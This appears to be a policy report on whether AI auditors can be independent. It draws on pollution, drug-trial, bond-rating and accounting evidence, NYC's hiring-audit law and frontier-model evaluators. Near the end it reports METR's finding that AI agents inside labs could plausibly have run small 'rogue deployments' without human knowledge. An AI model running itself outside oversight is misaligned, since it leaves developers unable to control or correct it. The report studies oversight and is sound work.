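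Uninvited auditors also need protection from the companies they test. A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a company's own terms, that researchers who test a system in good faith won't be sued or lose their accounts. Software security already has protections like this, along with bounties for people who report faults. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a workshop at which many speakers wanted the same for AI. One of them, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, said that existing law covers testing for security holes but needs to explicitly cover testing for bias, discrimination and harmful outputs. He also said that real examples of research stopped by legal fears would help the case, which suggests that campaigners had too few.

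In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for researchers who get around an AI system's technical locks to study problems such as bias. The office reviews these exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027. The state laws of 2026 help hired auditors much more than uninvited ones. Illinois gives its right of access to the auditor the developer hires, and California's AB 1405 protects an audit firm's staff from retaliation. In Europe, the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers demand data from the largest platforms to study certain risks, but this right doesn't cover a bank's credit model.

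Companies can reasonably object to a broad safe harbour because someone trying to extract instructions for a weapon looks much like someone testing whether the model will provide them. Supporters can reply that security researchers have long had the same problem, and that disclosure rules help to distinguish researchers from attackers. Such rules can require a researcher to report a flaw privately and leave time for a fix before publishing. That works less well for bias, because applicants rejected by a biased system may want to know straight away.

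### How an independent scheme can still fail

The Center for Democracy and Technology supports outside assessment but worries about how governments and companies will set it up. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's audits of hiring tools as an example of audits too narrow to change much.

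Taking payment away from the audited company doesn't fix a badly chosen scope. If the fund in Koivula and Tlaie's plan approved only tests for biological weapons, its assessors could be completely independent and still never check whether a model treats women fairly. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Center found that the industry's own proposals mostly target catastrophic risk. Hassabis's list of tests does too. Starting with catastrophic risk is defensible, because nobody can reverse a catastrophe, while a rejected borrower can at least apply elsewhere. But it would let a company advertise a clean independent assessment that didn't cover most of its users' complaints.

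Measurement is another difficulty. The Center's companion survey, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), notes that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. An auditor with no financial ties can still run a poor test, and may report the result with more confidence than it deserves.

Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote both pieces and once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, also doubts that good findings are enough. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* quotes her as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Rubio-Licht, 2026). She wants measurement standards, ways to tell the right people outside the company when a model fails, a clear division of responsibilities, and a duty to fix the problems testers find. The AI Assessment Fund would pay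 for an honest report of failure, but the company could still release the model. Hassabis's body could prevent the release once its tests became compulsory, but that would require government backing, which the three companies have so far failed to get.

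## Whether payment by the client changes what inspectors report

Nobody has run a controlled test of whether AI auditors reach different conclusions when someone other than the client pays them. Such a test would need similar systems audited under different payment arrangements, and an independent way to check the reports' accuracy. Researchers in other fields have run comparable tests with varying success, and the best was an experiment on audits of factory pollution in western India.

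### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and files a report with the state pollution board. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement at 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

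The old system already had many of the safeguards that supporters of a regulated audit profession want. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and could audit at most 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for a false report. But hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors probably never took the measurements, given how little they were paid.

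About half of the plants, chosen by lottery, moved to a new system for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

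Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants still on the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of plants there over the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously similar to one another, as the table shows.

| Share of smoke readings just under the limit (75–100% of it) | Old system | New system |
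|---|---|---|
| Reported by the auditor | 73% | 39% |
| Found by the repeat check | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop. Some false reporting remained, since 39% is well above 14%.

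About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants on the new system. In *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, J-PAL, a research centre to which the experimenters belong, gives this as a 28% fall. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because the pollution board rarely threatened closure or cut off the power when a plant was slightly over a limit, but did so more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants on the old system. If their readings are capped, the fall shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

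The experiment is excellent evidence that auditors whom the client chooses and pays can file false reports on a large scale, even with certification and compulsory rotation. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens elsewhere, because everyone involved in Gujarat already thought the audits were unreliable, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors or countries.

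### Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor

The Gujarat reforms were all introduced together, so the experiment can't show what payment did by itself. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of them would work alone. An auditor who earned more but faced no checks could simply keep the extra money, and one who faced checks but needed the plant to rehire it would still gain from a reputation for leniency.

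Some results hint at the effects of separate parts of the new system. Reported pollution at plants on that system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just when pay for accuracy began. There is also tentative evidence that the checks had their own effect. When a college had recently checked one of an auditor's plants, that auditor reported more accurately at plants on the old system, where the client still chose and paid the auditor.

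Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, and the plant still pays for the audit, but at a fixed price. The plant can therefore no longer shop around for an auditor or bargain over the fee.

Italy made a similar change to the audits of its town budgets. Mayors in effect chose the auditors until a reform replaced their choice with a random draw. The reform applied to each town when its current auditor's three-year term ended, from December 2012 onwards, and did not change the rules on pay. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that switched early with towns that switched later. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited and 57% won a second term. Afterwards both figures fell to about 1% or less.

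Towns with a randomly drawn auditor increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. They did this mainly by collecting more property tax, apparently from owners whom mayors had previously left alone. The effect was stronger where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term, and could therefore still hope for reappointment. This suggests that the hope of another contract does much of the damage, whoever's money is involved. Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, however, and not the accuracy of the auditors' reports. Italian auditors also advise the towns they audit, so some of the improvement may have come from better advice. (The large towns evidently missed the old system. In 2019 they won back the right to choose the head of the audit committee.)

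Factory inspections offer a more direct comparison of who pays. International clothing brands and other buyers use private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers, and either the buyer or the supplier may pay. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, all by one large firm. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid. They also reported fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before, and when the auditors had less training, and changing who pays wouldn't fix either problem.

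The study was observational, so the factories that paid for their audits may have differed from the others. For example, buyers might pay for audits mostly at suppliers they are worried about, and honest auditors would then find more violations there. But the pattern is what critics of client payment would expect, and the data come from 66 countries instead of one Indian state.

These studies suggest that, for the bank's credit model, stopping the vendor from choosing its auditor may be more useful than stopping it from paying. If the vendor must pay a fixed fee to whichever auditor a regulator assigns, it has little to offer for a favourable report except a bribe or a later job.

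### Drug trials

Medicine has the most data. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, pools 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

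| How often sponsored studies had this feature, relative to other studies | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results showing that the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Conclusions favourable to the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions that agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

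A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would find the same. The confidence interval for harms includes 1, so the two groups may not differ on harms. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) quotes Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, as calling this "definitive evidence" of bias. That is stronger than the review's own ratings of the evidence, which are moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions.

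Cochrane found that the sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment, and found no difference on the other standard measures of bias. This matters for AI because most proposals for checking auditors focus on their methods.

A study can follow every rule and still favour its sponsor, because the sponsor can choose a weak rival drug for comparison, describe a mediocre result generously in the conclusion, or decline to publish. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, separated these explanations by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by its maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

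Over the whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial than when the same drug was tested against the same rivals without that sponsorship. The sponsor's choice of rival can't explain the gap, since the rivals were the same, and differences in dosage, trial length and patients didn't explain it either. Most of the gap arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. The gap narrowed after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, though other things changed in those years too.

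Unpublished AI audits could have the same effect. Suppose the credit model has an even chance of passing any one honest audit, depending on which applications the auditor happens to sample. If the vendor commissions three separate audits and publishes only a pass, its chance of having a pass to publish is:

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

All three auditors could be honest. AI audit reports usually stay confidential, so an outsider couldn't tell that the other two existed.

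The pattern in medicine has exceptions. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, showed larger benefits when they had no industry funding. Yet 18 of 19 studies with industry funding reached a conclusion in favour of the drug, compared with 21 of 28 without it. Industry-funded studies may also produce favourable results because drug companies back better drugs. Influence can be a matter of degree. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding.

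### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A bond rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who read its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier, so researchers can compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bond before and after S&P changed.

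*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's when only Moody's charged issuers. Once S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in the bond market can't explain the change.

The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Ratings rose only for bonds where S&P had more reason to be generous, because the issuer was likely to pay a higher fee or had more to gain from a better rating. This makes the case for bias much stronger, since a harmless change in S&P's methods should have affected other bonds too.

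*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), however, argues that the agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default. On this view, the higher ratings were more informative. One possible reason is that a paying issuer shows the agency documents it would keep from an outsider. Defenders of paid AI assurance make a similar argument about access.

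Both could be true, because an agency might get better at ranking bonds from safest to riskiest while rating all of them slightly too high. In an AI audit with a pass mark, a similar upward shift would let borderline systems pass, even if the auditor understood them better than before.

### Why financial audits look different

The best contrary evidence comes from accountancy. An auditor that doubts a company can stay in business has to add a going-concern warning to its report. Clients dislike these warnings, so an auditor that wanted to protect its fees might leave one out.

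*Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between an auditor's willingness to issue a warning and the consulting fees, audit fees or total fees it earned from the client. A later American test, *Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies*, also found no significant link in a sample of 203 companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2013, for which a warning would have been right.

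Results from other countries are less reassuring. In Australia, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors with larger consulting fees issued fewer warnings to distressed clients. These auditors may have been lenient, but the profession has long argued that consulting teaches an auditor about the client. If so, some of the missing warnings might have been false alarms. Short and Toffel reviewed research on auditors in several fields in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* and concluded that auditors tend to be more lenient when they can sell the client something else.

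The usual explanation for the American results is that a lenient financial auditor has too much to lose. If a company collapses without a warning, its shareholders can sue the auditor, and other clients may leave. Inspection may also discourage leniency, but it can't explain the findings of DeFond and colleagues, who published them in the year Congress created the inspection board. The threat of lawsuits and a damaged reputation was apparently enough to deter leniency in this particular decision, though it hadn't been enough at Enron.

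These studies also address a narrower question than the Gujarat experiment did. They compare clients that pay their auditor a lot with clients that pay less, but in every case the client pays. If depending on the client at all made auditors a little lenient, and a bigger fee made no further difference, these studies would find no effect. Auditors also have the most to fear from a mistake about a going-concern warning, because a bankruptcy is public. They might be strict about these warnings and still be lenient about a disputed valuation that no one will revisit.

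### Four conditions and AI auditing

Four conditions may help explain why client payment does more damage in some fields than in others. If the truth is measurable, someone can show that a report was wrong, and repeat checks make it likely that someone will. Liability then makes the error expensive for the auditor. An auditor with many clients depends less on each one, and risks losing the others in a scandal.

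| Field | Measurable truth | Repeat checks | Liability | Many clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat pollution audits, old system | Yes | Almost none | Mostly on paper | Yes |
| Drug trials | Partly, over many trials | Yes, when others test the same drug | Mainly the manufacturer's, for harm to patients | Often not, since sponsors run many trials themselves |
| Bond ratings in the 1970s | Yes, but only years later | A rival often rated the same bond | Weak | Yes |
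| American financial audits | Partly | Yes, since Sarbanes-Oxley | Strong | Yes |
| AI bias audits | Partly | Rare | Weak | Yes, potentially |
| Tests of frontier models for dangerous abilities | Seldom | Rare | Weak | No |

These fields are too few to test the idea properly, and they differ in many other ways. But under Gujarat's old system, auditors filed false reports even though pollution was measurable and they had many clients, because nobody repeated the measurements. Having many clients does little to keep auditors honest if most of those clients want favourable reports.

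Carbon offsets show what can happen when auditors have to judge something that is hard to measure. If a project sells credits for protecting a forest, the auditor must judge how many trees would otherwise have been cut down. Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, report that more than 80% of issued credits might not reflect real cuts in emissions. They also examined 95 projects that earlier research had found to be overclaiming, all registered with Verra, the largest voluntary registry. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025), 64% of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024 had validated at least one of these projects.

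That percentage suggests that the trouble goes beyond a few rogue firms, but it isn't an error rate, because an auditor could approve hundreds of sound projects and one bad one. Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports that the two researchers blame financial incentives and an unconscious bias towards the client. But they have no comparison group of auditors paid by someone else, so they can't separate the effect of payment from the difficulty of the question.

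Part of an AI bias audit can be checked by measurement. Anyone with the table of applicants can recalculate an impact ratio, but deciding whether to pool the applicants takes judgement. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to check, as carbon offsets are. If a model fails to help a tester design a weapon, it may lack the ability or the tester may have asked badly, and no measurement would show which.

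Neither bias audits nor evaluations of frontier models are routinely rechecked by someone the client didn't choose. Liability is weak too, because the Illinois law doesn't penalise careless auditors and California's registration rule doesn't start until 2029. Bias auditors can look for clients among the thousands of employers and vendors that use or sell automated tools. Evaluators of frontier models have only a handful of possible clients and could lose a large part of their work if one left.

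AI bias auditing therefore meets one of the four conditions and part of another, so it looks closer to Gujarat's old system than to American accountancy. Frontier evaluation meets none of them fully. Repeat checks would be fairly cheap to add to bias audits, because a second auditor could often work from the same records as the first.

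## What audits of hiring software have shown

Bias audits of hiring software have the longest public record of any paid AI audits. Two vendors, pymetrics and HireVue, had released audits of their products by early 2021, and since July 2023 New York City has required employers to publish audits of the tools they use. Outsiders can therefore compare what the auditors examined with what they left out.

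### The pymetrics audit

pymetrics sold employers a set of twelve computer games for screening applicants. An employer first asked its best performers in a job, typically 50 to 100 people, to play the games. Software then learned how their play differed from other people's, and recommended applicants who played in a similar way. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tried it on more than 10,000 earlier players who had given their sex and race. It said it released only models that gave every group an impact ratio of at least 0.8.

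Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues at Northeastern University tested that claim in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). They agreed the scope with pymetrics in a contract and investigated five questions in the summer of 2020.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code calculate the impact ratio as pymetrics describes? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups |
| Do the models use a player's sex or race? | No, only the fairness test uses them |
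| Could a client get a biased model approved by supplying false data? | The researchers tried and failed |
| Could a careless or malicious employee release a biased model? | The software wouldn't prevent it, but staff fill in a checklist of over 100 questions and a second data scientist reviews the work |
| Does the way pymetrics fills in missing game data distort the fairness test? | Some groups had more missing data than others, but other ways of filling the gaps hardly changed the ratios |

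The researchers could read pymetrics' source code, which few outside auditors get to do. They also saw the records of seven client projects, including the full data for one, and watched an employee build a model to confirm that the code they had read was the code in use. They kept their tests secret from the company. But pymetrics had more than 600 active projects that year, and it selected the seven that the researchers saw. It said it chose five of them at random.

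pymetrics paid in advance, through a grant to the university. The researchers had considered working for nothing, but thought this would set a precedent that excluded auditors without another income and exploited graduate students. They could publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix the problem.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics passed the audit. For the model they studied most closely, the result held at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile of scores, so it gives little assurance to an employer that interviews only the top 5% of applicants.

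The most serious criticism of the audit is that it didn't test whether the games predict job performance. A lottery would normally pass the same fairness test because it would select every group at about the same rate, even though it ignores ability. An employer who read only that the product had passed might assume that someone had checked whether it worked.

The researchers reply that, as computer scientists, they weren't able to judge the games. They list the omission among the audit's limits and call the value of the games an open question. pymetrics had confidentially presented its own validation studies to them, and they urged the company to publish the results. Their answer is honest, but it doesn't explain why the team didn't include a psychologist.

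They had also agreed not to test combinations of sex and race, such as Black women. They reasoned that regulators didn't recognise these groups, so a company that gave up some accuracy to treat them equally might face a legal dispute. The audit therefore couldn't detect a model that was fair to women on average and to Black applicants on average but unfair to Black women.

### The dispute over HireVue

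HireVue's software scored applicants on their recorded answers to interview questions and on games. In April and May 2020, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, audited one use of the software, the ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. In the case ORCAA studied, the highest scorers went on to an interview, the lowest were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at the rest.

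ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) describes a very different method from the one used on pymetrics. The auditors reviewed HireVue's documents and asked its staff, a client, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the software might fail them. They then ranked the concerns and agreed a list of remedies with the company.

In its interviews, ORCAA learned of problems that a table of impact ratios would have missed. For example, HireVue sent about 5% of video answers to a human reviewer because they contained too little for the software to score. Minority candidates gave more of the very short answers, such as "I don't know", so their answers went to human review more often. HireVue began scoring short answers automatically, which closed this gap. ORCAA doesn't report whether the change affected these candidates' chances of getting an interview.

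ORCAA's published report gives no impact ratios for any HireVue assessment. It describes HireVue's procedure for calculating them and concludes that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA also found that the software accurately predicted the scores that trained human reviewers would have given. This is a weaker finding than showing that it predicts job performance, because software can copy reviewers' mistakes as well as their good judgement.

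ORCAA finished its report in December 2020, and HireVue released it the following month. *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021) directed readers to HireVue for a copy, and HireVue required them to accept a legal agreement first. Most people would have learned of the audit from HireVue's announcement or from the press.

HireVue's announcement (2021) quoted the audit's favourable conclusion and called the audited assessment "a representative use case". The auditor, ORCAA, had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business and that its work "was not a comprehensive audit". SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, a trade article for personnel managers, repeated the word "representative".

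The difference partly counts in HireVue's favour, because ORCAA had encouraged the company to pick a challenging case, which makes passing more meaningful. But the audit didn't cover the custom assessments that HireVue built around a client's own measures of performance, such as sales, though a customer who bought one could easily have thought it did.

At the same time, HireVue announced that it would stop analysing applicants' faces, and the headline of Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) linked the two events. According to ORCAA, the company had begun to phase out facial analysis before the audit started. The audit may have sped up the change, but it wasn't the original cause.

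ORCAA also accepted HireVue's word about which remedies it had carried out, and disclosed that it had done so. It praised HireVue for choosing to be audited and took the choice as evidence that the company cared about fairness. Few companies chose to be audited at the time, but ORCAA had a commercial interest in more of them doing so.

HireVue paid a second auditor, Landers, to check whether its assessments worked. He examined how they related to the job, and HireVue (2020) published his executive summary, dated October 2020. According to HireVue, Landers spent 18 hours in meetings with its scientists, reviewed nearly 1,000 pages of documents, and found "no weaknesses that critically undermine HireVue's approach". HireVue says it also spent "countless more hours" answering questions and in discussions to reach the final version. Some of that would be ordinary fact-checking, but readers can't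 tell how much the discussions changed.

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* looked at the early audits of hiring software and the incentives behind them. It concluded that auditing alone would not produce accountability, and called for specific standards enforced by a regulator.

### What New York City's law requires

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021. The city began enforcing it in July 2023, after postponing enforcement twice while it wrote the rules. The law and rules, reproduced in City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), bar employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool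 at least ten business days before using it. Applicants may ask to be assessed another way, but the employer doesn't have to agree.

The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law doesn't require the auditor to test for bias by age or disability, or to check whether the tool predicts job performance.

Impact ratios for combinations of sex and race can be much lower than those for sex alone. In one of the city's worked examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and women have an impact ratio of 0.82, just above the four-fifths mark. But only 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, for a ratio of 0.33. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so a few different scores would change that ratio a lot. The employer could publish this result and keep using the tool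 without breaking Local Law 144, though it might be breaking other anti-discrimination laws.

An independent auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgement. The rules exclude anyone who:

- is or has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool;
- has an employment relationship with the vendor, or with an employer that wants to use the tool, at any point during the audit;
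- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either of them during the audit.

The definition would exclude an auditor who owned the vendor's shares or had helped build its software. It doesn't mention audit fees, and its bans on jobs and financial interests apply only during the audit, so an auditor could join the vendor a week after finishing. The vendor can also arrange the audit itself, as it does in the city's example of pooled applicants.

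The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other single factor, or using it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Suppose two employers buy the same software. One gives its score 40% of the weight in a decision, and an interview and a written test 30% each. The other gives the score 30% and the interview and test 35% each. Only the first employer needs an audit, although a low score could lead either employer to reject an applicant.

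Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that the law essentially lets companies decide whether it covers them. Applicants can't see the software's weights, so they have no way to challenge a hiring decision.

### How many employers published audits

Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* found published audit results from just five companies in the law's first months, even with tips from lawyers and auditors.

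A larger search followed about five months after enforcement began. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such software, might have decided that its tool wasn't covered, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where nobody outside the company can tell whether it is obeying the law.

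Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some New York employers avoided the tools altogether because of the audit law, even though nobody was enforcing it. A low number of audits could therefore partly reflect fewer automated decisions. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fair the human decisions that replaced them were, and no law makes employers publish impact ratios for those.

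Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500 had a public audit.

Nearly all the audits in *Null Compliance* reported impact ratios above 0.8. The software may have treated groups similarly, since vendors have long designed their products around the four-fifths rule. But employers with bad results had good reasons not to publish them. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. A discrimination case could cost far more, and an employer that posted a ratio of 0.6 would be giving the other side evidence. The published ratios may therefore be better than the unpublished ones, as is often true of drug trial results.

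Gerchick and colleagues note that some auditors who have worked under Local Law 144 have argued that its audits are not holistic evaluations of hiring tools. *Null Compliance* reports that employers usually lease the software, so neither they nor the auditors they hire can normally inspect its workings or its training data. The Northeastern researchers had access to both at pymetrics, but an auditor working under the law may have only a table of applicants.

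### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. One company could have several, so the count doesn't show how many companies had problems. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the problems concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, public posting, and the auditors' independence.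 The department had taken the 32 names from research on employers that had published audits, so all 32 had at least tried to comply.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post by an IT company. State auditors made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, and only three reached the right place. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

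Better call handling would help only a little, because rejected applicants seldom know whether software made the decision or whether an unpublished audit exists.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. The first point is weak because the department had hardly looked for non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to train staff, track complaints and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, create a process for finding unreported violations, or fully investigate the potential violations the state had found. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells audits under the law and would gain from stricter enforcement, though their summary includes the city's side.

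### Changes in 2026

The department has since become a more active enforcer. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has more money, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm counts algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The firm sells help with investigations, so it has a reason to stress the risk of enforcement. Still, the new staff and budget remove much of the department's earlier excuse.

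The rules have barely changed. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists planned rules on hidden fees, self-storage and horse-drawn cabs, but none on hiring tools. The agenda runs to June 2027 and isn't binding. In 2022 the department proposed penalties under Local Law 144 that weren't on that year's agenda. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but doesn't change private employers' duties.

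### Which failures independence would fix

An auditor whom the audited company neither chose nor paid would have solved some of these problems and left others untouched.

| Problem | Main cause | Would a more independent auditor help? |
|---|---|---|
| HireVue controlled access to the report and described it too generously | Dependence on the client | Yes, if the auditor could publish the report itself |
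| ORCAA took HireVue's word that it had made the fixes | Dependence and limited follow-up | Partly, since somebody must also pay for a second visit |
| The pymetrics audit didn't test whether the games predict performance | Narrow scope | Only if whoever set the scope asked for it |
| Auditors can't classify some applicants by sex or race | Missing data | No |
| Most employers publish nothing | Employers' discretion and weak enforcement | No |
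| The city found one problem where the state found 17 | Weak enforcement | No |

The pymetrics audit left out the question that many employers would care about most, even though its contract protected the researchers unusually well. Audits under New York City's Local Law 144 would leave it out too, even if the city assigned and paid every auditor, because the law requires only selection rates and impact ratios.

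Missing data can also change a result, even when the auditor is honest. In the "culture fit" example, the employer couldn't classify 15 applicants, and the auditor left them out. If all 15 were women who scored below the median, the impact ratio for women would fall from 0.82 to about 0.69. In the city's pooled example, with 2,571 classified applicants and 250 unclassified, the women's ratio stays just above 0.80 even in the worst case. Anyone can do this calculation from a published summary, and a regulator could require auditors to report the worst case.

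Weak enforcement also limits what rules on independence can do. New York City already defined an independent auditor when state reviewers raised concerns about the independence of auditors used by companies the city had checked. A stricter definition would have made little difference unless someone at the department checked the audits against it.

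## Whether evaluators working inside AI companies can be independent

An evaluator of frontier models needs much more from the company than an auditor of hiring software, who can learn a good deal from a table of applicants. To judge whether a model would deceive its developer, for example, the evaluator may want unfinished versions of the model, records of its training, and its chain of thought (the text it writes while working through a problem). Only the developer has these, and until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, the developer mostly decides who sees them.

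An evaluator who takes no fee can therefore still depend on the company, because the company can decline to invite it back. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank about this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. It also explained how its need for good relations with the companies had affected the work:

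- Any company could leave the exercise silently until it had approved the use of its confidential information.
- METR set a fairly high bar before objecting to a redaction, and mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

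Leaving out a claim that you can't defend is ordinary caution. The possibility that a company withdrew without readers being told is more worrying. METR prepared a private report for each company before the company decided what METR could disclose, so a company could apparently have read the findings about itself and then withdrawn. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth withdrew. The companies had no veto over the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. Still, a reader commented under METR's post that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

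Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access close to that of its senior staff, which is meant to let them see more than visitors do. Joe Bak-Coleman, who studied industry ties in social media research, compares them to resident inspectors at nuclear plants. In the United States, those inspectors work for the government and a plant's owner can't send them away, whereas an AI company chooses which evaluators to admit, on what terms and for how long.

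### The evaluators and their money

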